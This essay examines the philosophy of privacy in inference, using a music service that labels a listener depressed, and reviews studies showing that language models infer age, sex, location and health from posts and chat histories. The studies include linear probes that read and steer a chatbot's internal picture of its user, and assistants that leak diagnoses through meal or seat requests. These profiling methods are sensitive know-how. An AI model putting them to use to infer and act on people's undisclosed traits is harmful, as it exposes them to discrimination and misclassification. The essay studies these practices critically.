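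The objection shows that a use parameter needs limits, but not that privacy norms never cover use. The rule on psychotherapy notes covers use and disclosure together, and a patient would find that natural. She cares that the notes serve her treatment, and a hospital that mined them to market its own clinics would let her down even if it told no one outside. A use norm can also take the same form as a flow norm, with a subject, an information type, a holder acting in some capacity and a condition, and an evaluator can assess it by the same interests, values and purposes. The hiring case falls outside privacy norms because the employer broke a norm about fair treatment, which would apply equally if everyone knew the applicant's sex.

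The theory can also cover use without an added parameter, because transmission principles already govern what a recipient does later. Someone who accepts information in confidence, for example, must not pass it on, even years later. Similarly, a subscriber could be sending her listening history on the condition that it is used only to choose songs. Case 2 then breaks a condition of the original flow, and so does case 3 if the condition also rules out deriving facts about her health. On this reading, Roemmich and colleagues have made explicit something that Nissenbaum's theory could already express.

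The strict theorist can accept the form of this argument and still ask for evidence that the condition exists, since nobody stated it and the service's terms probably permit much more. Adding use as a sixth parameter would require the same kind of evidence, because including use in every norm does not establish which uses people accept.

Rules on use also carry a political risk, because a company that wants to collect everything has reason to prefer rules that apply only after collection. Nissenbaum asks in the title of a 2017 manuscript whether privacy must "give way to use regulation". Datta and colleagues say that use restrictions should work alongside limits on collection and disclosure. They have a strong reason to say so, since their own procedure assumes that the company does not try to evade it.

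## Rival accounts: the wrong of knowing and the harm of use

Most of the writers discussed so far start from the norms of a context. Others explain what is wrong with inference without relying on such norms. Some philosophers think coming to know or believe something about a person can wrong her, whatever happens next. Some lawyers and computer scientists think an inference matters only when someone uses it in a way that hurts her. On the philosophers' account, a stored label that nobody acts on could be a real wrong, while on the other account it could matter very little.

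### What a person did not mean to reveal

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up got an alert when someone they followed on Twitter posted something that suggested distress or suicidal thoughts. Nobody told the people whose posts Radar scanned or asked for their consent. Samaritans said privacy was not an issue because the posts were public. A petition accused the charity of breaching people's privacy, and it withdrew the app nine days after launch.

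Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, trace the charity's defence to a view of the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Thomson held that people who let information out waive their right to privacy over it, even if they do so by accident. The same would seem to apply to anything that others can infer from it. Rumbold and Wilson's case against this has three premises:

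1. A person keeps a right until she waives it.
2. Waiving a right is something people do on purpose.
3. Someone who means to reveal one fact does not thereby mean to reveal everything that follows from it.

They conclude that people keep a right over facts they would not have released had they realised others could infer them. The argument is meant to work whatever the right to privacy protects, although they explain it using Andrei Marmor's view that the right protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to others. Everyday cases support the second premise. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car, for example, has not given the car away. Carelessness can make some duties impossible for others to keep. If neighbours argue with the windows open, one can't help hearing the argument, but one can decline to follow the details and certainly avoid repeating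 them.

Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she wants to keep secret. She posts her genetic code online under her name to encourage others to donate theirs to research, without realising that a specialist could find the disorder in it. Brian, a researcher, finds it and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think Brian violates her right to privacy, and most readers will agree that he wrongs her. But someone who holds the strict view can condemn Brian for passing the information to the newspapers, just as they can condemn Radar for sending alerts to followers.

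They also raise a possible counterexample to their own view, and this one does isolate inference. Annabel chats to Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he works out her condition from her stories. They accept that Holmes infringes her right if he makes any effort to work it out. This is much less obvious than the case against Brian. They soften the claim by saying that an infringement justified by other considerations does not violate the right, and by excusing conclusions that people can't help drawing. For example, one taste of a friend's coq au vin may be enough to show that he did not spend the summer training as a chef.

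They also limit the duty to facts that someone has reason to think were private and that the person concerned would have wanted to keep private. They would let analysts search people's tweets for signs of flu, because flu carries no stigma, but not for signs of severe depression. This duty covers the streaming service almost exactly, and Target's marketers too.

Mainz replies that, on some accounts, consent is an act of communication, so people can waive a right through what they communicate even if they did not intend to. That would defeat the second premise. Mainz also argues that the duty would be absurdly demanding. In Mainz's example, Jones loves talking about his pickup truck but keeps his politics to himself. His neighbour Tim knows that owners of that model usually vote Republican, and that he won't be able to stop himself inferring that Jones does too. If Rumbold and Wilson are right,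 Tim must look away when Jones drives up and cover his ears when Jones talks about the truck, although Jones wants him to listen. The duty would also give someone too poor at logic to draw the inference a reason not to take a logic course.

The example is persuasive because Tim makes the inference without choosing to. For the streaming service, people had to collect the questionnaires, train the model and run it on her log, and they could have stopped at any point. So a duty not to infer that would be ridiculous between neighbours may be quite easy for a company to keep.

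### Beliefs that wrong people

The worry about control is more serious for accounts that locate the wrong in the belief itself. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) separates two ways morality might bear on belief. First, it might affect whether a belief is justified, for example by raising how much evidence someone needs when a mistake would be serious, which philosophers call moral encroachment. Second, the belief might wrong the person it is about, because beliefs mediate our relationships and partly make them what they are. Basu calls this doxastic wronging.

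The usual example comes from a chapter by Basu and the philosopher Mark Schroeder. A man with a long history of alcoholism has been sober for eight months. He goes to a reception, resists the wine and comes home proud. But another guest has spilled wine on his sleeve, and when his wife smells it, he can see that she thinks he has started drinking again. She has not said or done anything, and her evidence is decent, yet he feels let down and she seems to owe him an apology. Basu and Schroeder reason that people care what others think of them as well as what others do to them, and that thinking well of each other is part of marriage, so a belief can fail someone before anybody acts on it.

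The account best fits relationships between spouses or friends, who seldom use classifiers on each other. A subscriber has no comparable relationship with a music service.

*Don't Look* (Munch 2021), a dissertation on the ethics of privacy, considers inferences closer to the service's model, of the form "most Fs are Gs, this is an F, so it is probably a G". Munch argues that such inferences can invade privacy, even though the evidence usually supports only a degree of confidence and not outright belief. Whatever makes it wrong to X-ray a stranger's safe, such as the danger that someone will abuse what they learn, may also apply when they learn only that something is very probable. Munch concludes that there is no principled reason to treat the two kinds of evidence differently. Mainz answers that the X-ray is objectionable because of how the viewer got the evidence, whereas a statistical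 guess may start from information that was properly obtained.

Munch's argument is strongest when the statistics are good, but those linking music to depression are not. A company that writes "probably depressed" beside a listener's name claims more than its evidence supports. According to moral encroachment, such a claim also needs more evidence than a guess about someone's favourite band does.

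Munch also defends a stronger claim, that privacy rights can bear directly on what people ought to believe, and that people therefore sometimes have a duty to suspend judgment about others' private affairs. Thomson, by contrast, thought that looking or listening could violate someone's right to privacy but that "simply knowing something" about them never could. Munch argues that the considerations people usually cite in support of privacy rights also support such a duty.

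The main objection is that duties require the ability to comply, and people usually can't choose what to believe. Someone standing in the rain cannot decide to think it is dry. If belief follows the evidence, nobody can owe it to others not to believe what the evidence shows. Munch admits that the argument requires people to have enough direct control over their beliefs, that this is controversial, and that Thomson's defenders could treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the premises. Mainz adds that most theorists think racist thoughts violate nobody's rights until someone acts on them.

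Munch's later paper, *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, avoids most of this difficulty by arguing that the wrong lies in inquiry. Someone inquires when they have a question in mind and take steps to answer it, such as gathering evidence or drawing inferences. Munch proposes that every violation of the right to privacy is an inquiry, or at least involves steps that could form part of one, although many inquiries violate nothing. In one example, Barrack hides a camera in Dough's house and never watches the footage. In another, Shoshana reads Linda's diary but reasons so badly that she comes away with only false beliefs. Neither has learned anything, yet both seem to have violated a right. This account suits the streaming service better than one based on belief, because a company can choose whether to investigate its customers, and doing so can violate their privacy even if the resulting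 label is wrong.

Schneider (2024), in *Analogous Wrongs*, proposes that a privacy violation is a state of knowledge or belief that relies on illicit reasons. Schneider compares this to direct discrimination, which is disadvantageous treatment on an illicit ground, such as race or gender. This account avoids condemning every belief with a certain content, but it needs a test for which reasons are illicit, and a time of day, such as three in the morning, is hardly a suspect ground like race.

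### Whether a machine can be the knower

In cases 2 to 4, quite possibly no employee ever reads the label. Richard Posner, then an American federal appeals judge, argued in a 2005 *Washington Post* article about intelligence agencies that machines cannot invade anyone's privacy merely by collecting and processing data, because a computer is not sentient. The agencies' computers searched huge amounts of data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter, which kept officers from reading most of it, so on this view the machine is a safeguard.

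The question arose again in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet and phone data the US National Security Agency collected. According to Munch, the philosopher Kevin Macnish concluded that the agency had mostly not violated people's right to privacy, because it had not looked at most of the data, though it might have done wrong in other ways.

One reply is that the operator can look at any time. Munch discusses a version by the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks people have a right to *robust* privacy, meaning privacy that does not depend on someone else's restraint. On her view, someone violates this right by gaining the ability to invade another person's privacy while intending to do so now, later or if circumstances change. Munch objects that this counts too much as a violation. If Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda and never uses it, she has a bad plan but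 has not yet violated Miranda's right.

The streaming service has gone further than Sophia, because it has run its model on the subscriber and stored the result under her name, where anyone with the right permissions can read it. So the reply works well for the stored label, even on Munch's stricter view, but badly for case 4, where no label is stored. Engineers would have to train a second network to extract a guess from the recommender's numbers, as Escobedo and colleagues did with gender. Until they do, the service is in roughly the same position as Sophia.

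Another reply is that a system can act on what it represents. Much of what people fear about being known is how others will treat them, and a program that picks her advertisements can treat her as depressed without anyone reading the label. In case 2 the label functions much as a belief does in a person, since it depends on the evidence and guides what happens next. People already talk about organisations in this way. A bank knows its customers' balances even if no clerk has looked them up, and Munch notes in passing that groups can inquire and know. Posner's computers discarded most of what they scanned rather than acting on a conclusion about every customer.

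This reply also covers case 4, because the recommender's numbers affect the next song, but it does not cover the stored label, which affects nothing. The reply also needs a limit, because otherwise it would imply that a thermostat knows when people are at home. A reasonable limit is that the system must treat the person differently because of something that amounts to a fact about her. It is unclear whether the numbers in case 4 meet that test, for the same reason that Nissenbaum had trouble naming their information type.

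Mainz uses machine inference to support the opposite conclusion. If Tim asks a model how Jones votes, Tim draws no inference in his own mind. Mainz concludes that Tim has violated no rights, even if some thoughts can. But Tim then reads the output and forms a belief, so anyone who thinks beliefs can wrong people will say that he has merely delegated the inference.

### Harm in place of knowledge

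Daniel Solove, an American law professor, would avoid the question of who knows what by having the law match its protections to the harm and risk that come from collecting, using or transferring data. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove argues against laws that give extra protection to "sensitive" data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. If ordinary data can reveal sensitive facts, nearly all data are sensitive, and the category no longer separates some data from the rest. Whether data hurt people also depends more on what someone does with them than on what they are about. *What's Privacy Good for?* repeats Solove's example of a religious leader who wants as many people as possible to know his role but does not want anyone to discriminate against him because of it.

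On this account it makes no difference whether a company received a fact or inferred it, so nobody has to decide whether an inference is a flow.

Engelmann and Nissenbaum link Solove to a position they call privacy nihilism, which gives up on categories of data because AI can supposedly infer everything from everything. They think the premise rests on "conceptual overfitting", which means forcing a complicated concept onto data that barely represent it because the data are easy to get. They compare this to the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. For example, developers who want to predict political orientation collect everything on the profiles of social media users who state their party, train a model on it, and apply the model to users who haven't stated one. Engelmann and Nissenbaum argue that such a model finds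 resemblances, and that nobody has asked beforehand what political orientation is or which data would bear on it. AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts protein structures, had a much better foundation. Its training data came from a shared archive to which more than 50,000 biologists had been contributing protein structures since 1971.

This is a good argument against the claim that everything can be inferred from everything. It weakens Solove's conclusion less, because legal categories of sensitive data are already hard to defend if some everyday data sometimes reveal sensitive facts. Inaccurate inferences can also harm people.

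*What's Privacy Good for?* surveyed 400 college and university students about AI systems that infer personal data, either to predict who will drop out of a course or to pick job candidates. Each student considered 14 possible harms and six types of data. They expected the use of demographic or personality data to lead to stereotyping, discrimination or manipulation, but were much less likely to regard such data as inherently private. This supports Solove's point that privacy laws protect the wrong thing. However, the students were predicting harms from a list the researchers gave them, so the survey does not show how often such harms occur or whether people would think of them unprompted.

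The voyeur is the oldest difficulty for a harm account. Suppose a man watches his neighbour undress through a gap in the curtains, never tells anyone, and treats her just as before. She is no worse off in any ordinary sense, yet nearly everyone thinks that he wronged her. A defender can reply that being watched is itself a harm. But then being secretly classified as depressed could be one too, and the defender can no longer simply say that a stored label does no harm until someone uses it.

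### Predictive privacy

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff takes a position between the two accounts. Under Mühlhoff's 2023 definition, someone's predictive privacy is violated when others use data about many other people to predict personal information about her, without her knowledge and against her will. Nobody has to know or believe the prediction, and she does not have to show that it hurt her. But Mühlhoff worries about predictions for the reasons Solove would give, chiefly discrimination and social inequality. Mühlhoff's 2021 version of the concept was closer to Solove's view, because it was introduced as protection against differential treatment.

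Mühlhoff's most useful idea is the "prediction gap". A study of volunteers yields statistical knowledge about a group, and a company crosses the gap when it turns that knowledge into a prediction about one person. This answers the question Bun and colleagues left open, since on Mühlhoff's account the wrong occurs when somebody runs the model on the subscriber, however harmless the training was. It also explains why her consent to share her data does not settle much, since the company relies on other people's answers to interpret her songs.

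Mainz considers a similar complaint about Facebook, which can infer the politics of someone who has no account from what her friends post. Mainz replies that people make such inferences all the time, since almost anything we say about ourselves lets others guess something about our friends. Nobody thinks it is a violation to notice that all of a woman's friends vote the same way. Mainz allows that Facebook may have improperly learned who her friends are, by importing users' phone contacts without asking the people in them. Mühlhoff can answer that the concern is what he calls prediction power, the advantage that platforms gain from holding data about everyone. This is a sensible reason to regulate platforms, but it does less to show that any particular prediction wrongs the person it is about.

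The phrase "against her will" also needs clarifying. The subscriber cannot object to a prediction she has never heard of, so the phrase must mean that she would have refused. A company that infers listeners' moods in bulk cannot tell which of them would have refused.

### The three disputed cases

None of these writers discusses the music service, so the table gives what their accounts seem to imply.

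| Account | Case 2: label chooses advertisements | Case 3: label stored | Case 4: no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumbold and Wilson | infringes her right | infringes her right | doubtful, since nobody obtains the fact |
| Basu | a wrong only if the company can have beliefs | a wrong only if the company can have beliefs | probably no belief, so no wrong |
| Munch, on inquiry | can violate her right | can violate her right | probably no inquiry into her health |
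| Mühlhoff (2023) | violation, if she would have refused | violation, if she would have refused | depends whether the numbers count as a prediction |
| Solove | depends on the harm the advertisements do | a risk, with no harm so far | depends on what the songs do to her |

The entry for Munch in case 4 is debatable. The recommender's task is only to predict which song the listener will play next. But Munch also considers Bob, who idly points a new X-ray machine at what he takes to be a bare wall and sees into Mary's house. Munch treats Bob as the careless counterpart of a spy, much as criminal law has negligent versions of intentional crimes. A company that builds a detailed picture of people's moods without asking what it has built might be careless in the same way.

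### The doctor and the employer

A woman goes to her doctor about a bad knee. The doctor notices how she talks and how tired she looks, and concludes that she is depressed. Her manager reaches the same conclusion from her sick days and late log-ins. She wanted neither of them to know, and both have learned it from evidence she let them have for other reasons. Most people would say that the doctor has done her job and that the manager has pried.

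Rumbold and Wilson could say that both infringed her right but that the doctor was justified, because treatment is in the patient's interest. It is odd, though, to think that a doctor needs a justification for noticing an illness. They would do better to say that people who visit a doctor can reasonably expect the doctor to notice illnesses. But what people can reasonably expect depends largely on social norms. Rumbold and Wilson accept this when they say that publishing a photograph of a married woman with her hair down might violate her privacy in an Orthodox Jewish community but not elsewhere.

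Mühlhoff's definition has the opposite problem. Medical diagnosis is prediction from data about many other people, so the doctor's conclusion would count as a violation if the patient did not want anyone to reach it. Basu cannot appeal to the content of the belief either, since both people believe the same thing. She can appeal to the difference between the two relationships, which seems right, but then what each person may conclude depends on the relationship.

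Solove can say that the manager is more likely to hurt her. But suppose the manager is kind and quietly gives her lighter work until she feels better. She may well be better off, but many employees would still object to a manager who keeps track of their mental health. If their unease counts as a harm, that harm depends on who made the inference. The students in the survey also judged harm by context, expecting inferences about creativity and motivation to produce biased and inconsistent decisions in education but not in hiring.

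Contextual integrity explains this more directly. Patients go to doctors partly so that someone will notice what they have missed, and noticing serves the purpose of medicine. An employer needs to know whether the work is getting done, which does not usually require a view about anyone's mental health. In his dissertation, Munch quotes the philosopher James Rachels, who made much the same point when he wrote that if someone is our doctor, it "literally is his business to keep track of our health". Munch develops this into an account on which people who enter a relationship commit themselves to its norms, and others fail to respect those people by ignoring the norms. He suggests that all privacy violations might be failures of this kind, and cites Nissenbaum as holding a similar view.

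The explanation works well here because everyone knows what doctors and employers are for. The limits of what a music service should know are less clear, since listeners already expect it to notice their tastes, and a taste for slow songs at three in the morning is not clearly separate from a mood.

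## What AI systems infer without disclosing it

Cases 2 to 4 would matter little in practice if companies had only music to work with, because music is poor evidence of a person's mood. But people reveal far more about themselves on forums and to chatbots than to a music service, and language models have become good at inferring things about people from what they write.

### Guessing from Reddit posts

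In the first large test, *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight facts about each person: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 85.5% of the time on its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. Sex was the easiest attribute to infer (97.8%) and income the hardest (62.5%). The "hook turn" remark that gave away Melbourne comes from this work.

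The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves. They estimate that the model did the same job about 240 times faster and at a hundredth of the cost. After a commercial tool removed names, places, dates and similar details, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before.

An answer counted as right if it matched the researchers' own reading, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The researchers scored only the attributes about which they felt at least "quite certain", which left 1,066 labels out of a possible 4,160. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers on the quarter of the facts that those readers could find, and doesn't show that it could have worked out the rest. The result is still impressive, because the readers could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while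 the model could not.

### Where accuracy stands now

In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred personal attributes from invented dialogues more accurately than human annotators did. The range of attributes that models could infer also grew. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a profiler that inferred an average of 86 separate attributes from each Reddit user's posts.

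The better tests check the guesses against what people say about themselves. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to guess the age and sex of 208 Reddit users from their histories. These users had given both facts in the tags that some forums show beside a username, and the researchers first filtered out comments that disclosed them directly. The program was right 84.6% of the time, counting an age as correct if the guessed range contained it. It also cites the posts behind each guess, which typically made up about 3% of a person's history. A simpler method, which puts the whole history into one prompt as Staab and colleagues did, was right 94.8% of the time, against 85.3% for GraphProfiler, among the 143 users whom every method could process.

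Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, come closest to the position of a company analyzing its own users' chat histories. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves, and had an open model, Llama 3.3, guess each user's country, gender and age from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four brackets. Most of the signal for country and gender was in the first 5% of a person's history.

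The model misidentified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as other nationalities, often American or British. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Its written reasons relied on stereotypes, such as that people who ask technical questions are men and people who write fluent English are American.

The evidence on mental health comes from invented conversations. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a model on 240 of them. The model's first guess was right for 74.6% of the mental-health attributes it inferred. People who discuss their mental health with a chatbot already tell it a good deal, so this result is weak evidence of what a company could learn from their shopping or the music they listen to.

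| Test | Text | Standard of correctness | First-guess result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | 520 Reddit profiles | the researchers' reading | 85.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | 208 Reddit histories | users' own tags | 84.6% |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1,057 ChatGPT histories | users' own reports | 0.51 to 0.86 by attribute |
| *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* | 240 invented chats | attributes written into the chats | 76.5% over all attributes |

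These figures probably understate what companies can do today, because both 2026 tests on real people used models released in 2024. Larger models also tend to do better. Staab and colleagues found that Llama 2 rose from 51% to 66% between its smallest and largest versions, and *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports the same general trend within two model families, but not between them. A better model would not necessarily fix the poor results for music, though, because no model can extract more about a person than the text contains.

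### Profiles that stay inside

According to Engelmann and Nissenbaum, search engines and social media platforms infer thousands of attributes about their users, including moral and political views, to target advertising.

Companies infer users' ages quite openly. In August 2025 YouTube began estimating which of its American users were minors from signals such as the videos they searched for and watched, and the next month OpenAI announced a similar system for ChatGPT. Companies use these estimates to restrict what an account can do. This resembles case 2 with a protective purpose, and many parents would approve. But an adult mistaken for a teenager has to prove her age to lift the restrictions, for example with an identity document. A wrong inference can thus lead to an ordinary disclosure that she would not otherwise have made.

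*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious kind of profile. Its program uses screenshots or email from a person's computer to write propositions about them in plain English, each with a confidence score. From a wedding invitation on the screen, it might infer with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that he needs to buy or rent a suit. It also estimates how fast each proposition will go out of date, since a user will usually be a PhD student for much longer than he will be fixing a particular bug.

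Eighteen people judged the propositions the program had inferred about them from their email. They rated 76% accurate overall, and all of those to which the program had assigned its highest confidence level. This is good evidence because the judges were the people described.

The design keeps the profile under the user's control, and applications can query it only with permission. If the design works as intended, only the user receives the inferences about her, and it is hard to see whose norm they could breach. The program also has a filter, modelled on contextual integrity, that tries to discard observations the user would not expect it to record. The filter consults the profile to predict what she would expect, so the program has to infer things about her to respect her privacy.

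A company that holds a chatbot's memory is in a different position. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) ran a small pilot in which twelve language models kept a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. Nine steadily added inferred attributes, roughly five to fifteen a round, and the five that accumulated fastest removed at most 5% of earlier ones. The pilot had only two invented users, and its instructions told the models to preserve earlier entries, so it shows little about real products, but it does show how labels like the one in case 3 could accumulate without anyone deciding to store a particular fact. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) examines how acceptable people find inferences from their own ChatGPT histories.

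### Attributes that nobody writes down

In case 4, the attribute exists only in a model's internal numbers. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) searched the lists in Llama 2 Chat, an open chatbot from Meta, for facts about the user. Each list has 5,120 entries.

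Their tool was the linear probe. It multiplies each number in the list by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p(x)=\sigma(\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2+\dots+\theta_{5120}x_{5120})$$

Here $x$ is the list, the $\theta$s are the weights, and $\sigma$ maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations with users whose attributes they already know. Since a probe does little more than add, a high score suggests that the attribute was already easy to read from the numbers.

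On conversations held back from training, the best probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. But Chen and colleagues got these readings by adding the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" after the user's last message, which comes close to asking the model to infer the attribute. A second set of probes, which read the model's internal numbers at the end of the user's own message without this prompt, were between 91% and 96% accurate. This second setup is closer to case 4.

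There are two reasons to distrust even those scores. First, chatbots invented the conversations, following instructions to play, say, a male user and to make the conversation reflect it. Second, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on only the wording of these conversations, and it scored 92% to 98%. Since the text alone was enough to predict users' attributes, Garg concludes that the probe scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them.

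The other reason is the test on real people, in which nineteen volunteers chatted with the system. After six turns, its inferences about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all the volunteers had at least a college degree, all but two were under 35, and eleven were women. A display that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right 86% of the time, assuming neither of the two older volunteers was over 64.

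The better evidence came from changing the numbers. Chen and colleagues moved the list in the direction that a probe associated with an attribute:

$$\hat{x}+N\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the direction and $N$ sets how far to move. They then asked 30 questions for each attribute, once with the list moved one way and once the other, and had GPT-4 guess which reply went with which kind of user. It guessed correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions. In one example, a user asked how to get to Hawaii and the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

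The model contains something like a dial for the user's wealth, and turning it changes the answers. This doesn't prove that the dial moves without intervention in an ordinary conversation, or that it moves as far as the researchers moved it. The volunteers' sessions offer weak evidence that it does. One man who had not mentioned his gender saw the display classify him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

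For case 4, this makes the chatbot a more worrying example than the music recommender. Escobedo and colleagues found traces of gender in a recommender's numbers but did not test whether its choice of songs depended on them. Neither study looked for depression. Probing also bears on Nissenbaum's difficulty about naming the information, because researchers who build a probe can label a previously unnamed direction "low socioeconomic status". A company that never builds a probe does not have that label.

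### When use gives the inference away

Cases 2 to 4 assume that a company can act on what it has inferred without telling anyone. This looks doubtful for AI assistants that write to other people. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *InferPriv* on five current models, using invented users whose stored records pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or money trouble. The assistant had to answer a routine message for the user, such as one about a hotel booking or a company dinner. A second model, which saw only the reply, then tried to guess the attribute.

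They counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without drawing on the sensitive records. They also subtracted the guesses that succeeded when those records were missing:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le 5} I(y_i,a)-\max_{i\le 5} I(y_i^{\varnothing},a)\Big]$$

Here $I(y,a)$ is 1 if the guesser names attribute $a$ after reading reply $y$, and 0 otherwise. The replies $y_i$ come from an assistant with the sensitive records, and $y_i^{\varnothing}$ from one without them. The assistant wrote five replies for each combination of user, attribute and task, and a single revealing reply counted as a leak.

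The table gives the results when the assistant had instructions not to overshare, allowing the guesser three guesses.

| Assistant | Reply names the attribute | Guesser infers it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The leaks came from details meant to be considerate, such as a request for a low-sodium meal, an aisle seat near the restroom or a fridge for medication. More reasoning did not help much, and deleting the name of the condition from the stored records did not help either. Given a tax record that listed insulin and glucose monitors but no longer mentioned diabetes, the assistant could still arrange the trip around the illness. Across all the attributes, GPT-6.1 Sol leaked about as much with the names removed (25.3%) as with them left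 in (25.2%).

The rates are somewhat inflated. The guesser is a strong model instructed to hunt for private facts, and a hotel clerk would try less hard. The measure also counts a fact as "inferred" unless the reply contains a word from a fixed list. A reply that asks for a kosher meal or mentions carrying insulin on board therefore counts as "inferred", although most readers would say it discloses the fact outright.

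Still, the result matters for the dispute about transfers, because it gives people who hold the strict view a practical reason to want norms on use. They can object to a reply to a hotel, since everyone would count it as a transfer, but the leak is hard to detect. Datta and colleagues' rule checks the attributes with which the sender has tagged a message, and nobody would tag a request for unsweetened drinks as health information. A rule against sending the label would also allow most of these replies, whereas a rule against using the label for tasks that don't need it would have stopped the leak earlier.

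### High scores and thin concepts

The discussion so far takes the scores at face value, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum think privacy scholars do too readily. Their idea of conceptual overfitting (forcing a complicated concept onto convenient data) is the best general argument for caution.

Their main example is the study of Instagram photos and depression. Its researchers paid online workers to fill in a standard depression questionnaire, sorted them into depressed and healthy groups by their answers, and trained a model to tell the groups apart by the colours of their photos. Doctors use such questionnaires as one piece of evidence, alongside interviews, medical history and physical examinations. At best, the model had learned to predict a questionnaire score. Calling the result a marker of depression gives it the authority of a diagnosis, although nobody had made one.

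The problem gets worse when developers chain guesses, which Engelmann and Nissenbaum call proxy hopping. In one study they describe, researchers used a phone's motion sensor to identify how someone was moving, then used the movement to identify an emotion. If each step were right 80% of the time and the errors were independent, both would be right only 64% of the time.

They also ask what accuracy would be enough, and admit that they cannot say. A model that guessed from photographs of faces whether people were Democrats or Republicans was right 72% of the time. One way to judge this is to measure it in bits. If the two parties are equally common and the errors fall evenly, the guess supplies

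$$1-H(0.72)\approx 0.14\ \text{bits}$$

of the one bit that would settle the matter, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. This is about as much as Eve learned about Bob's rank among ten students by coming first. For rarer attributes, 72% is even less use for picking out individuals. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 subscribers are depressed and a model classifies 72% of each group correctly. It would flag 144 people who are depressed and 224 who are not, so most of the labels would be wrong.

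This criticism hardly applies to some of the language-model evidence. Melbourne is known for the hook turn, a driving manoeuvre, so anyone can check how that clue supports the conclusion. When Khan and colleagues asked two people to judge the posts that their program cited alongside random ones, without knowing which were which, the judges found the cited posts supportive 85% of the time and the random ones 33%. The criticism applies much better to Zaman and Garimella's results, since a model that assumes programmers are men is relying on a correlation that has nothing to do with what it is to be a man.

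This offers only limited comfort, because better concepts would make inferences more accurate. People have more reason to fear an accurate inference about their depression than an inaccurate one.

### Whether a false inference is about anyone

Suppose the subscriber is cheerful and just likes slow songs late at night, but the service has labelled her "probably depressed". It is unclear whether the service now has information about her health or has made a mistake.

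Mistakes of this kind may be common. Sun and colleagues gave twelve models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person went beyond the evidence. By task, the share ranged from 27% for the most concrete to 59% for the most imaginative. Asking a model to describe an apartment it knows nothing about encourages it to make things up, so the rates would presumably be lower in ordinary use. Sun and colleagues counted an unsupported claim as a failure even if it happened to be true of the invented person, so their figures measure how often the models guessed, not how often they were wrong.

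One answer is that information has to be true. This fits Dretske's view, which ties information to what an observer could learn, because nobody can learn something false. A false label would then not count as a flow of health information, so the cheerful subscriber would have no complaint under contextual integrity, while her depressed neighbour with the same label might. The service could not tell from its own files which of its labels breached a norm. Worse, the sale to an insurer in case 1 would not be a breach whenever the label was wrong. But if a doctor tells an employer about a diagnosis that later turns out to be mistaken, nearly everyone would say that she broke her patient's confidence.

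This answer can be defended when the music service sells its inference to an insurer. The insurer learns something true, that the service rates this woman as probably depressed, and can act on it. This defense doesn't help when the service keeps the inference in-house, because the service already knows how it rates her and no healthcare norm covers that fact.

Someone could instead treat information as a property of the method rather than of each label. Mutual information works this way, averaging over everyone the model classifies. A wrong label then belongs to a flow as long as the model does better than chance, and the better the model, the larger the flow. This answer is tidy and fits Benthall's definition. But as a classifier gets worse, the flow shrinks while the number of people with false labels grows, so the theory would provide weaker grounds for objecting to mislabeling as more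 subscribers were mislabeled.

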